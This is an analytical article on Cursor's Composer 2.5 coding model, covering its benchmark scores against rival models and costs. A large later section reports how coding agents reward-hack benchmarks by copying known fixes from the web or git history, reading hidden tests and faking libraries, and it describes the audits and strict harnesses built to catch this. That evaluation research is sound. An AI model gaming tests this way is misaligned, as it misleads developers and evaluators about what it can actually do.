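The textual feedback that Cursor added in Composer 2.5 is better suited to training communication style than a length penalty. The penalty is based on the number of tokens in the final message, so it penalizes a useful explanation as much as padding of the same length. With textual feedback, Cursor can use one hint to shorten a message and another to add a missing detail.

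The launch post gives no example of a hint about style or communication. It also doesn't mention the length penalty or the auxiliary rewards, so Cursor may have kept, changed or dropped them. The post lists effort calibration as something that improved but doesn't connect it with textual feedback.

Cursor says Composer 2.5 follows complex instructions more reliably. In version 3.2 of CursorBench, Cursor added problems on instruction following and advanced tool use. Composer 2.5 had scored 63.2% on version 3.1. It later scored 56.1% on version 3.2, according to July 2026 figures in LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026).

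That is a drop of 7.1 points. With the same change, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lost 5.9 points at its extra-high effort setting, while Anthropic's Opus 4.8 lost 1.5 and Sonnet 5 gained 0.3, both at max effort. Instruction following may therefore not be one of Composer 2.5's strengths relative to its rivals. The evidence is indirect because these are overall scores, not results on the new problems alone. Composer 2.5 could still follow instructions better than Composer 2 did.

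### The effort curves

The launch post includes a chart labeled "effort curves" but doesn't explain it. Build Fast with AI's *Cursor Composer 2.5* (2026) describes a chart from the post that fits the label. The chart plots CursorBench 3.1 scores against average cost per task, with the cost axis running from $12 down to $0. Cursor later used the same two measures for the chart on its benchmark page.

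Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 appear as curves because users can choose how much these models reason before answering. Each point on a curve is one effort setting, and higher settings generally score better and cost more. Composer 2.5 is a single point, scoring about 63% at less than $1 per task, and Composer 2 is another point at about 52%.

The chart shows that Composer 2.5 gets a high score for its cost. It doesn't show effort calibration, because neither axis measures how hard a task is. A model that spent the same amount on every task could be at the same point.

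Effort calibration matters more for Composer 2.5 than for Opus, which lets developers turn the effort down for a small fix. Cursor's results show Composer 2.5 as a single point with no effort settings, so the model itself has to adjust how much work it does for each request.

### Tokens and steps per task

Cursor's benchmark table from July 2026 gives average tokens and steps for each model:

| Model and effort setting | CursorBench 3.1 score | Tokens per task | Steps per task |
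|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | 15,152 | 37 |
| Composer 2 | 52.2% | 14,163 | 40 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.9% | 9,446 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 62.6% | 13,329 | 40 |
| Opus 4.7, low | 48.3% | 13,164 | 29 |
| Opus 4.7, max | 64.8% | 62,989 | 96 |

Composer 2.5 scored 11 points higher than Composer 2 while using 7% more tokens and three fewer steps, so the improvement clearly didn't come from working much longer. Both models use about 50% to 60% more tokens than Kimi K2.5. Cursor's training as a whole therefore made the model work more on these tasks, whatever effect the length penalty had.

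Composer 2.5 also used about a quarter as many tokens as Opus 4.7 at its max setting, and scored only 1.6 points lower. GPT-5.5 at its high setting got nearly the same score as Composer with slightly fewer tokens. Token comparisons between companies are less exact, because each company's models divide text into tokens differently.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured far larger totals on its own tasks, with 1.4 million tokens per task for Composer 2.5 and 1.7 million for Composer 2, according to Amplifying's *Cursor*. An agent reprocesses its growing record of files and command output at every turn. Artificial Analysis probably includes those tokens in its totals, while Cursor counts only the tokens the model writes.

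Composer 2.5's lower total may be due partly to chance and not only to greater efficiency, because the Fast variant, the same model on a faster service, used 1.6 million.

### Does effort rise with difficulty?

On its product page, Cursor says that Composer 2.5 "pushes harder on long-running problems and responds quickly to simpler ones". The average token counts in Cursor's table can't confirm this, because a model that writes 15,000 tokens on every task would have the same average as a calibrated model that writes 3,000 on the easy half and 27,000 on the hard half. CursorBench also consists of ambiguous tasks that involve several files, so it probably has few of the simple requests on which a calibrated model would save the most work.

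A later version of the benchmark allows a rough check. Cursor introduced new long-horizon problems in CursorBench 4.0, and scores fell sharply. If a model adjusts its effort to the difficulty of the task, its token count should rise:

| Model and effort setting | Tokens, version 3.2 | Tokens, version 4.0 | Change in tokens | Change in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 14,286 | 17,347 | +21% | +24% |
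| Sonnet 5, medium | 26,200 | 39,114 | +49% | +41% |
| Sonnet 5, max | 92,882 | 149,257 | +61% | +63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 9,747 | 10,111 | +4% | +19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 28,320 | 42,944 | +52% | +106% |

Composer 2.5 worked more on the harder benchmark, as Cursor's claim implies, but the increase was modest given that its score halved, from 56.1% to 27.7%. Sonnet 5 increased its effort much more at both settings. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, increased its effort more than Composer 2.5 at max but wrote hardly any more at medium.

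This is only weak evidence against good calibration. The tasks in version 4.0 differ in kind as well as difficulty, and Cursor may have changed its harness between the two sets of runs. More effort also might not have helped much, since Sonnet 5 at max wrote 61% more tokens and its score still fell from 61.5% to 34.1%.

Cursor could settle much of the question with data it already has, since it calculates average costs from the tokens each model used on each task. It would need to group the tasks by difficulty and publish the tokens and steps for each group. The measure of difficulty should not depend on Composer's behavior, and could be the time a developer needs or the share of other models that solve the task. Results for Composer 2 on the same tasks would show whether calibration had improved.

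Successes and failures should also be separated, because a short success on an easy task is efficient, but a short failure on a hard one may mean that the model gave up too soon. Cursor could test for this by making the model stop earlier or continue longer than it chose to. If Composer 2.5 is well calibrated, it should solve far fewer hard tasks when stopped early and only a few more easy tasks when made to continue.

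## Benchmark scores against Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5

At launch, Cursor compared Composer 2.5 with Composer 2 and two leading rivals, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Cursor's product page gives results from three tests:

| Test | Composer 2.5 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 69.3% | 69.4% | 82.7% | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.8% | 80.5% | 77.8% | 73.7% |
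| CursorBench 3.1, rivals at their highest setting | 63.2% | 64.8% (max) | 64.3% (extra high) | 52.2% |
| CursorBench 3.1, rivals at their default setting | 63.2% | 61.6% (extra high) | 59.2% (medium) | 52.2% |

On each test, Composer 2.5 beat Composer 2 by 6 to 11 points and came within two points of Opus 4.7. It scored two points higher than GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 13 points lower on Terminal-Bench.

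### The two public tests

Terminal-Bench uses automatic tests to check an agent's work on the command line. Some of the tasks resemble everyday engineering, while others, such as computing chess moves, are closer to puzzles. SWE-bench Multilingual is the version of SWE-bench with issues from projects in several programming languages. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the median reference solution in this test and the related SWE-bench Verified changes only 7 to 10 lines.

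Cursor tested its own models on these two benchmarks, but took the scores for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 from Anthropic and OpenAI. It ran Composer 2 in its own harness and averaged five runs of Terminal-Bench, according to Apidog, a maker of developer tools. The launch post for Composer 2.5 doesn't describe the test set-up, which was probably similar.

A model's score depends a lot on who runs the test. The Composer 2 report lists 11 scores that developers reported for their own models alongside scores from Cursor's harness or the official leaderboard. The developer's score is higher in 10 of the 11 cases, by 1.7 to 12.5 points. For example, Moonshot reported 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, but the model scored 65.1% in Cursor's harness. Developers know best how to set up their own models, and they have a reason to publish their best result.

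Each company ran its own model for the scores in the launch table, so the comparison isn't obviously unfair to the rivals. But the tiny differences between Composer 2.5 and Opus 4.7 on the public tests could easily come from how the tests were set up. GPT-5.5's 13-point lead on Terminal-Bench is harder to explain that way.

SWE-bench Multilingual also distinguishes poorly between models. Moonshot's self-reported score for Kimi K2.5 was within a point of Composer 2's, although the two models were 25 points apart on CursorBench.

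### CursorBench

CursorBench tasks, taken from Cursor engineers' own sessions, involve larger changes and shorter requests than the public tests. In the version that the Composer 2 report describes, the median task changes 181 lines of code. The median request is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks. In one task, the agent has to examine hundreds of chat responses, work out the rules that normal ones follow, and design a detector for a subtle fault in how the product streams its text.

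There is a good case for testing agents with short requests, which show whether an agent can work out what the developer wants. Such a request may have several good solutions, but public benchmarks tend to count only a narrow set as correct, so they either mark good alternatives wrong or describe the task in unnatural detail.

Private tasks are also much less likely to leak into training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified after finding that leading models could reproduce reference solutions from memory. Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 also scored almost as high as GPT-5 on that benchmark (73.3% versus 74.9%), although broader tests showed a larger difference.

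Competitors' models have outscored Cursor's on its own benchmark. GPT-5.4 beat Composer 2 by 63.9 to 61.3 on version 3. In Cursor's July 2026 table for version 3.1, eight entries rank above Composer 2.5, led by Anthropic's Fable 5 at max effort with 72.9%.

Outsiders can't inspect CursorBench's tasks and grading or repeat a run. Even if Cursor runs the benchmark fairly, Composer's training gives it an advantage. Cursor trained Composer 2 on tasks that imitate Cursor sessions, with the same tools, and tracked its CursorBench scores during training. Cursor was likely to keep changes that raised those scores, even if they helped only with this kind of work. Rival models use Cursor's tools without that training. The advantage is real for people who work in Cursor, but it makes the score a weaker guide to the model's ability elsewhere.

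Cursor warns that small differences in score may not be statistically meaningful. It runs the tasks several times to reduce variation, but the benchmark page doesn't give the number of tasks. If there were 200 tasks, Opus 4.7's lead of 1.6 points at max effort would amount to about three tasks.

*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* points out that Composer 2.5 "pulled ahead" of both rivals at their default settings. This comparison is useful for developers who keep the defaults, but Opus 4.7 defaults to extra high, its second-highest setting, while GPT-5.5 defaults to medium. GPT-5.5 scores four points below Composer 2.5 at medium and one point above it at extra high.

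Scores from different versions of CursorBench can't be compared. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on version 3 and 52.2 on version 3.1. Version 3 tasks were originally edits, refactoring and bug fixes. For version 3.1, Cursor added problems on understanding a codebase, finding bugs, planning and code review, and changed the grading of some edit tasks. Composer 2.5 scored 63.2 on version 3.1, 11 points higher than Composer 2. Comparing that score with Composer 2's 61.3 on version 3 would make the improvement look like only two points.

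### The independent test in May 2026

Artificial Analysis published its own results two days after the launch. Its Coding Agent Index averages three tests and scores each model together with its harness. *Cursor’s Composer 2.5* (2026) gives Opus 4.7 a score of 66 at max effort in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 a score of 65 at extra high effort in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Composer 2.5 came third with 62, at a small fraction of their cost per task. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* later gave scores of 67 for Opus 4.7, 65 for GPT-5.5 and 63 for Composer 2.5.

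Third place was a big advance on Composer 2, which had scored 48. The improvement was very uneven:

| Test | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA | 12% | 47% | +35 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 64% | 66% | +2 |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA | 69% | 72% | +3 |

SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA tests whether an agent can change existing code, and SWE-Atlas-QnA tests whether it can answer questions by tracing how a codebase works. Seven-eighths of Composer's total gain came from SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA. Excluding that benchmark, its average rose only from 66.5 to 69. Its two-point gain on Terminal-Bench is much smaller than the 7.6 points in Cursor's launch table.

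Composer 2.5 scored 47%, comparable to Opus 4.7 at max effort, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* ranks it first on this test. That result depends heavily on this one test, and Artificial Analysis had no check for reward hacking in May. Cursor later reported that Composer 2.5 sometimes looked up known answers during benchmark tests.

### A different coding test

Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA with DeepSWE in June, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes DeepSWE as a set of 113 tasks in five programming languages from the company Datacurve. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch instead of adapting existing changes to a project, so that no model could have learned the solutions in pretraining. The prompts are about half as long as those of SWE-Bench Pro, but the solutions need 5.5 times as much code, according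 to Datacurve's *DeepSWE*.

In July, Artificial Analysis also made the scoring of SWE-Atlas-QnA stricter. Agents had earned partial credit for meeting some of the grading criteria, but after the change, an answer that missed any of them earned nothing.

Artificial Analysis' comparison pages *CodexとCursor CLI* and *Claude CodeとCursor CLI* give the scores after both changes. Cursor CLI is Cursor's command-line tool.

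| Agent | Index 1.3 | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-Atlas-QnA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high, in Codex | 61 | 64% | 84% | 36% |
| Opus 4.7, max, in Claude Code | 50 | 40% | 74% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5, medium, in Cursor CLI | 46 | 37% | 73% | 28% |
| Opus 4.7, medium, in Cursor CLI | 45 | 32% | 71% | 34% |
| Composer 2.5 in Cursor CLI | 38 | 16% | 67% | 31% |
| Composer 2 in Cursor CLI | 27 | 0% | 65% | 18% |

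More than half of Composer 2.5's drop from 62 to 38 came from SWE-Atlas-QnA, where its score fell from 72% to 31%, likely because of the stricter scoring. The drop therefore doesn't mean that the model got worse.

Composer 2.5 went from four points behind Opus 4.7 to 12 behind, and from three points behind GPT-5.5 to 23 behind. DeepSWE accounts for about two-thirds of each new gap.

Composer 2.5 ranked first on SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA with 47%, so GPT-5.5 can't have scored much higher on that test. On DeepSWE, GPT-5.5 scored 64% and Composer 2.5 scored 16%, so Composer 2.5's drop wasn't simply due to DeepSWE being harder for every model. Composer 2.5 may be weaker at tasks that need longer solutions, as DeepSWE's do. Answers it had seen or could find, or training on very similar tasks, may also have raised its score on the older SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA. The scores aren't enough to tell which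 explanation is right, and more than one may be.

The table supports Cursor's claim that Composer 2.5 handles long tasks better than Composer 2. Composer 2.5 solved 16% of the DeepSWE tasks, or about 18 of 113, while Composer 2 solved almost none. Partial credit had also hidden most of the improvement on SWE-Atlas-QnA, where Composer 2.5's lead over Composer 2 grew from three points to 13 under the stricter scoring.

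The claim that Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 is weaker. The two models scored about the same on short repairs and on the kind of session that Cursor collects, but Opus 4.7 solved two and a half times as many tasks on DeepSWE. Cursor's launch table showed them tied on Terminal-Bench, while in an independent test Opus 4.7 led by seven points at max effort. GPT-5.5 scored 84% in the same test, close to OpenAI's own figure.

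### What the index implies about CursorBench

Cursor runs Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on CursorBench in its own harness, which could put them at a disadvantage. Artificial Analysis tested both models at medium effort in Cursor CLI and in their developers' own tools. Opus 4.7 scored 45 in Cursor CLI and 40 in Claude Code, so Cursor's harness seems to have helped it. GPT-5.5 scored 46 in Cursor CLI and 54 in Codex, with a 20-point difference on DeepSWE. CursorBench may therefore understate what GPT-5.5 can do in Codex.

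GPT-5.5 still did better than Composer 2.5 inside Cursor CLI. At medium effort, it led by eight points on the index but trailed by four on CursorBench 3.1. The two tests use different tasks, so both results can be right. But Composer 2.5 doesn't keep its lead at the default settings on the index, where the tasks are longer and more precisely specified.

Composer 2.5 also scored almost as high as stronger models on CursorBench 3.1. Opus 4.8, the successor to Opus 4.7, scored 63.8% at max effort, less than a point above Composer 2.5 and one point below Opus 4.7. On version 1.3 of the Coding Agent Index, Opus 4.8 at max effort scored 61, which was 11 points above Opus 4.7 and 23 above Composer 2.5.

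Cursor's later versions of the benchmark were less favorable to Composer 2.5. On version 3.1, Composer 2.5 led Sonnet 5 at max effort by two points, but it trailed it by 5.4 points on version 3.2 and by 6.4 on version 4.0. Cursor's decision to publish those versions suggests it wasn't only trying to make its own model look good.

In August 2026, Elon Musk publicized a result in which Grok 4.6, a model from his own AI company, took first place on CursorBench 3.2. It scored 70.8%, against 70.5% for Fable 5 and 70.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026). A lead of 0.3 points is too small to mean much. But the question of Cursor's independence has become more pressing, because SpaceX owns Cursor and the benchmark now belongs to the same company as one of the leading models on it.

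### Checks for reward hacking

In August, Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.4 of its Coding Agent Index, which gave zero to any Terminal-Bench attempt that passed by reward hacking. Artificial Analysis also moved to Terminal-Bench 2.1 and ran all 89 tasks. Composer 2.5 scored 68% on Terminal-Bench, one point higher than before, and its index score stayed at 38, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Code vs. Cursor CLI*.

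GPT-5.6 Sol's Terminal-Bench score at max effort dropped from 88% to 83%. The new checks were introduced together with a new edition of the test, so it's unclear which caused the drop. There is no sign that Composer 2.5's Terminal-Bench result depended on cheating.

This is only limited reassurance about the May scores. Artificial Analysis had removed SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA two months earlier, so these checks did not cover the 47% score that accounted for most of Composer 2.5's gain.

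In the current version of the index, according to its methodology page, another agent, Claude Sonnet 5 running in Claude Code, reviews every Terminal-Bench attempt that passes. It reads each command and response, along with the tests and the reference solution. An attempt gets zero if the tested agent edited the tests, copied the reference solution or got the answer from the internet. Agents may install software and read a library's documentation. They may also search for the solution, as long as they find nothing and then solve the task themselves.

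In September, Artificial Analysis moved to Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 harder tasks. In October, it replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode, a test from the company Cognition that grades changes to open-source projects by whether a maintainer would accept them. The November version, 2.1, uses new editions of FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench, both with checks for reward hacking.

None of the three tests from May remains in its original form. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* advises comparing scores only within the same set of tests, so Composer 2.5's scores of 62 and 38 aren't comparable with a score from November.

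### Composer 2.5 among later models

Version 1.4 allows a fair comparison with models released in the months after Composer 2.5. The Grok 4.5 score comes from Artificial Analysis' *CodexとGrok Build*.

| Agent | Index 1.4 | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, extra high, in Claude Code | 68 | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max, in Codex | 65 | 69% |
| Grok 4.5, high, in Grok Build | 64 | 60% |
| Qwen3.8 Max in Claude Code | 61 | 52% |
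| Opus 4.7, max, in Claude Code | 52 | 40% |
| GLM-5.2 in Claude Code | 43 | 29% |
| Composer 2.5 in Cursor CLI | 38 | 16% |
| Kimi K2.6 in Claude Code | 34 | 17% |

By August, Composer 2.5 was 30 points below the best agent in this table. Two Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, had also passed it.

Composer 2.5 scored almost the same on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench as Kimi K2.6, Moonshot's successor to Kimi K2.5, the model that Cursor had started from. Composer 2.5's higher index score came from SWE-Atlas-QnA, where it scored 31% and Kimi K2.6 scored 16%. The comparison is rough because the two models ran in different harnesses, but it suggests that Cursor's training improved Kimi K2.5's performance on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench about as much as Moonshot's own next release did.

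Grok 4.5 solved nearly four times as many DeepSWE tasks as Composer 2.5. It ran in Grok Build, which was then still a separate tool from Cursor. Grok 4.5 was the first result of SpaceXAI's joint training with Cursor, according to *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026).

On long coding tasks, Composer 2.5 is well behind the leading models of late 2026, and the gap has grown since August. In October, Meta reported 79.0% for its Muse Wonder Full on DeepSWE 1.1, which has the same tasks as the original DeepSWE but revised grading. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* ranks 32 models, and the lowest has 42.2%. Composer 2.5's 16% came from a different harness, but that probably doesn't explain the 26-point gap between it and the lowest-ranked model.

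## How much of the public scores came from finding known answers

SWE-bench Multilingual and the related SWE-Bench Pro reuse problems that programmers have already solved. To make a task, the benchmarks' developers take a public project, return its code to the state before a particular change, and give the agent a description of what needs doing. Tests from the original change check the agent's solution. But the original solution is usually still on GitHub, so an agent with internet access can look it up.

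The solution may also be on the agent's own machine. Most projects use Git, which keeps every version of the code. If the benchmark's developers restore the old files but leave the later history in place, the agent can find the fix without going online.

A model can also remember a fix from its training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an extreme case in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, recited the task's description and the exact code of the fix. Cutting off the internet and the history stops a model from looking up a fix but not from recalling one. Memorization seemed much milder on SWE-Bench Pro, where none of the models OpenAI tested could reproduce a complete fix word for word. OpenAI published those results in February 2026, before Composer 2.5 existed.

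### Cursor's audit

Cursor published a study of how coding agents look up known answers on 25 June 2026, five weeks after it released Composer 2.5. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain used a language model to audit 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro tasks by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at max effort. The auditor saw the task and everything the agent did, but not whether the attempt passed. It judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

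In 57% of the rollouts, Opus found the original change or the corrected file on the web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the project's history. Jain also describes an agent that found a web page containing a task's hidden tests and reference solution, and another that obtained the hidden tests and wrote the expected error message into its code.

An agent may start looking for an existing fix because it notices that the problem is old. One task from SWE-bench Multilingual concerned a 2019 bug in jq, a command-line tool for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug, but the copy of jq installed on its machine was newer and worked correctly. The agent concluded that someone had already fixed the bug, which pushed it toward searching for the fix.

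Jain reports no comparable audit of Composer 2.5. In the one example from Composer, the model found the fix in the project's history and applied it directly. Jain also doesn't report checking the auditor's judgments against human reviewers', so the 63% figure may be somewhat inaccurate.

### Scores in the strict harness

Cursor then reran the tests in a strict harness. It replaced each project's history with a single entry containing the starting code, and restored the full history only for scoring. It also blocked internet access except to approved package registries, where developers download software libraries.

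| Model on SWE-Bench Pro | Standard harness | Strict harness | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |

Composer 2.5 had the largest drop in the study. It solved about 150 fewer of the 731 public tasks than before, a 28% drop. Opus 4.8 solved 16% fewer, and its lead over Composer grew from 12 percentage points to 19.

A model can look up answers to tasks it could have solved anyway, so its score may drop by less than the number of answers it looked up. If Opus retrieved 63% of its successful solutions, it did so on about 400 tasks, yet it solved only about 100 fewer in the strict harness. It could apparently solve around three-quarters of those 400 tasks without finding the answer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. An unnamed leading model copied fixes from GitHub on 351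 tasks that it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them.

Composer 2.5 may therefore have looked up many more answers than its score suggests. Or it may have looked up fewer, but mainly on tasks it couldn't solve, which would also produce a large drop. Cursor could find out which by running its auditor on Composer's rollouts.

The same problem affects Jain's conclusion that reward hacking is far more common in newer models. Jain takes Opus 4.6's loss of less than one point in the strict harness as a sign that older models cheat less. But according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, read a sample of rollouts and attributed about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes on SWE-Bench Pro to answers found in the project's history. The figure was about 18% for the newer Opus 4.7 and zero for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

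Datacurve reviewed only about 90 rollouts per model and was promoting a rival benchmark. Still, both its finding and Cursor's could be right if Opus 4.6 mostly looked up answers to problems it could have solved anyway. Other research is also divided. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a study that found less reward hacking in more capable models.

### The launch comparison with lookup restricted

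Cursor's launch table for Composer 2.5 didn't include SWE-Bench Pro, but it did include SWE-bench Multilingual. Jain gives strict results on that test for Composer and both launch rivals:

| Model on SWE-bench Multilingual | Launch table | Cursor's standard harness | Strict harness | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, max | 80.5% | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 77.8% | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
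| Composer 2.5 | 79.8% | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |

At launch, Composer 2.5 appeared to be within a point of Opus 4.7 and two points ahead of GPT-5.5. In the strict harness, it was nearly nine points behind Opus and almost three behind GPT-5.5.

Finding known answers explains only part of Composer's change relative to Opus 4.7. The launch table used Anthropic's own score for Opus, but Opus scored higher in Cursor's standard harness at max effort, where it already led Composer by 5.7 points. The restrictions widened that lead by 3.2 points. They account for almost all of the reversal between Composer and GPT-5.5.

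Jain's table has 18 entries because every model except Composer appears at several effort settings. Composer 2.5 ranked ninth in the standard harness and last in the strict one, one point below Opus 4.7 at low effort. The lower entries have similar scores, so Composer's exact rank matters less than how far its score dropped.

The study doesn't include Composer 2, although Cursor presented Composer 2.5 mainly as an improvement on it. Without a strict result for the older model, nobody outside Cursor can tell how much of the six-point gain on SWE-bench Multilingual came from better programming and how much from better searching for known answers.

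Cursor also published no strict results for Terminal-Bench, the other public test in its launch table.

### What else affects the drop

The strict harness also blocks legitimate work. Programmers routinely read documentation online, and a project's earlier history can explain why its code is written a certain way. Composer may have failed some tasks because it could no longer consult such material. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a setup that removes only the history after the original problem report, but blocks the internet completely.

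Another option is to leave the internet open and examine what the agent finds. Artificial Analysis now does this for the FrontierCode test in its Coding Agent Index. A program scans each rollout and gives it a zero if the agent opened the original change or downloaded the known solution. A language model judges less clear cases, such as downloading a file from a copy of the project. This can distinguish reading a manual from copying the answer, but it depends on the checks catching every copied answer.

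Faulty tasks may also have contributed to the drop on SWE-Bench Pro. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI stopped recommending the benchmark. Some hidden tests require details that the task description omits or contradicts. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description specified one space but the hidden test required two.

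An agent can pass by copying the original fix but not by following that description. In the strict harness, Composer may have failed some tasks it solved sensibly, because only the original code would pass. Its score of 54.0% could therefore understate its programming ability, although some other broken tasks accept incomplete solutions.

The instructions matter as well. Jain found that agents tried to hack more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), all four Qwen models tested scored higher on SWE-Bench Pro when their prompts included explicit instructions about Git. So Composer's drop of 20.7 points could be larger or smaller in a set-up other than Cursor's.

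Cursor's copies of the test environments were also out of date. The SWE-bench developers had since removed later code history from theirs, so models would probably have fewer chances to cheat in a new run with open internet access. But *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* found that SWE-Bench Pro's public environments could still contain later versions of the code. In any case, Opus 4.8 found most of its answers on the web.

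The strict harness may also have let some answers through. It can't remove what a model memorized in training, and a package registry might offer a later release of the project the agent is supposed to fix. Jain calls the network restrictions a "best-effort control".

Cursor had a commercial reason to publish the study. Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code and names CursorBench, on which Composer 2.5 looks much better. In Cursor's July table for CursorBench 3.1, Composer was within a point of Opus 4.8 at max effort, while the gap on SWE-Bench Pro in the strict harness was 19 points. CursorBench has no public fixes to find, but it has the limitations of a private test run by the company that trained the model.

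On the other hand, the worst result Cursor reported was for its own model. It also lowered a score it had used to promote Composer 2.5 weeks earlier, and said it didn't consider Composer's standard SWE-Bench Pro score reliable. If Cursor had only wanted to discredit public benchmarks, it could have published the Opus results and left Composer out. Its numbers for Composer are therefore more credible than its recommendation of CursorBench.

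The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, had already found, independently of Cursor, that agents were taking fixes from GitHub and from project histories. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the nonprofit hid the histories and blocked GitHub before publishing its own scores.

### Later repairs to SWE-Bench Pro

Two groups have since tried to fix the benchmark. In September 2026, Zheng and colleagues released *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, which blocks code-hosting sites, hides test files and revises 102 tasks. According to Dan and colleagues, blocking the leaks caused one model to fail 186 tasks it had previously passed and pass 15 it had previously failed.

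That is a net loss of 171 tasks, or about 23 points if the comparison covered all 731, which is close to Composer's 20.7. The paper also reports gains and losses separately, which Cursor's totals don't. A model's results vary from run to run, so some would change even without new restrictions. If chance were the main cause, gains and losses should have been about equally common. Losses were 12 times as common as gains, so the restrictions clearly mattered.

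Dan and colleagues at Reflection AI and at Scale AI, the company that created SWE-Bench Pro, released their own revision of the benchmark in October. They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, leaving 642. Engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspected faults. When one rewrote a task description, another who hadn't seen the original solution had to solve the task from the new text alone.

In this version, the agent's machine can connect only to the service running the model. The evaluators then apply the agent's code changes to a fresh copy of the project before grading it. They added this step because some agents that couldn't download a library built a fake one, which passed on the agent's machine but failed on the fresh copy.

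Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the revised tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems solved 87.2%. Newer models can therefore pass nearly all of these tasks without looking up the answers during the test, though they may still remember some of the answers, because the fixes are older than the models. Dan and colleagues didn't test Composer 2.5.

Even the revised tests accept some wrong solutions. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports a working shortcut for 23 of 100 sampled tasks. In one, a function that was supposed to rewrite any search query could pass with a table of answers to only the 16 queries in the tests. This doesn't show that the models in the published results used such shortcuts.

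Blocking the answers also doesn't stop models from looking for them. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models unseen problems in an environment where the answers couldn't leak. Nearly every model still tried to find them, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that models learn this habit from RL environments that leak solutions. That would fit Composer 2.5, which recovered traces of deleted code during training, but Cursor hasn't tested whether those training tasks led to the model's behavior on benchmarks.

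### The Artificial Analysis score from May

Cursor's study also raises doubts about Composer 2.5's strongest independent result, its 47% on SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis removed that test from its index in June because some models had copied solutions from project histories. Neither The Decoder nor Artificial Analysis gives a figure for Composer, so how much copying raised its score is unknown.

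Other models' scores give only a hint of how much lookup raised Composer's. In Datacurve's sample, GPT-5.5 never took a fix from the history. It scored 31% on the same test in Codex, 16 points below Composer. Either lookup or faulty tasks could explain some of that gap.

If Composer had lost the same 28% of its passes as in Cursor's study, its 47% would have been roughly 34%, and its overall index score of 62 would have been about four points lower. The true effect could be larger, since Gui found that models search most on hard problems, or smaller if Artificial Analysis's set-up gave agents fewer ways to find the answers.

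## What it costs per token and per task

Composer 2.5 was much cheaper to use than the models that scored higher in the strict harness. Estimates range from a few times to sixty times cheaper, depending on which variant a developer uses and how the estimate treats cached text.

Cursor sells the model in a standard and a Fast variant, which it says are equally intelligent. It charges separately for fresh input, cached input and output. The agent's record goes back to the model at every turn. The server can save its results from processing the earlier part, so Cursor charges less for this cached input.

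| Price per million tokens | Fresh input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5, standard | $0.50 | $0.20 | $2.50 |
| Composer 2.5, Fast | $3.00 | $0.50 | $15.00 |
| Composer 2, standard | $0.50 | $0.20 | $2.50 |
| Composer 2, Fast | $1.50 | $0.35 | $7.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 |

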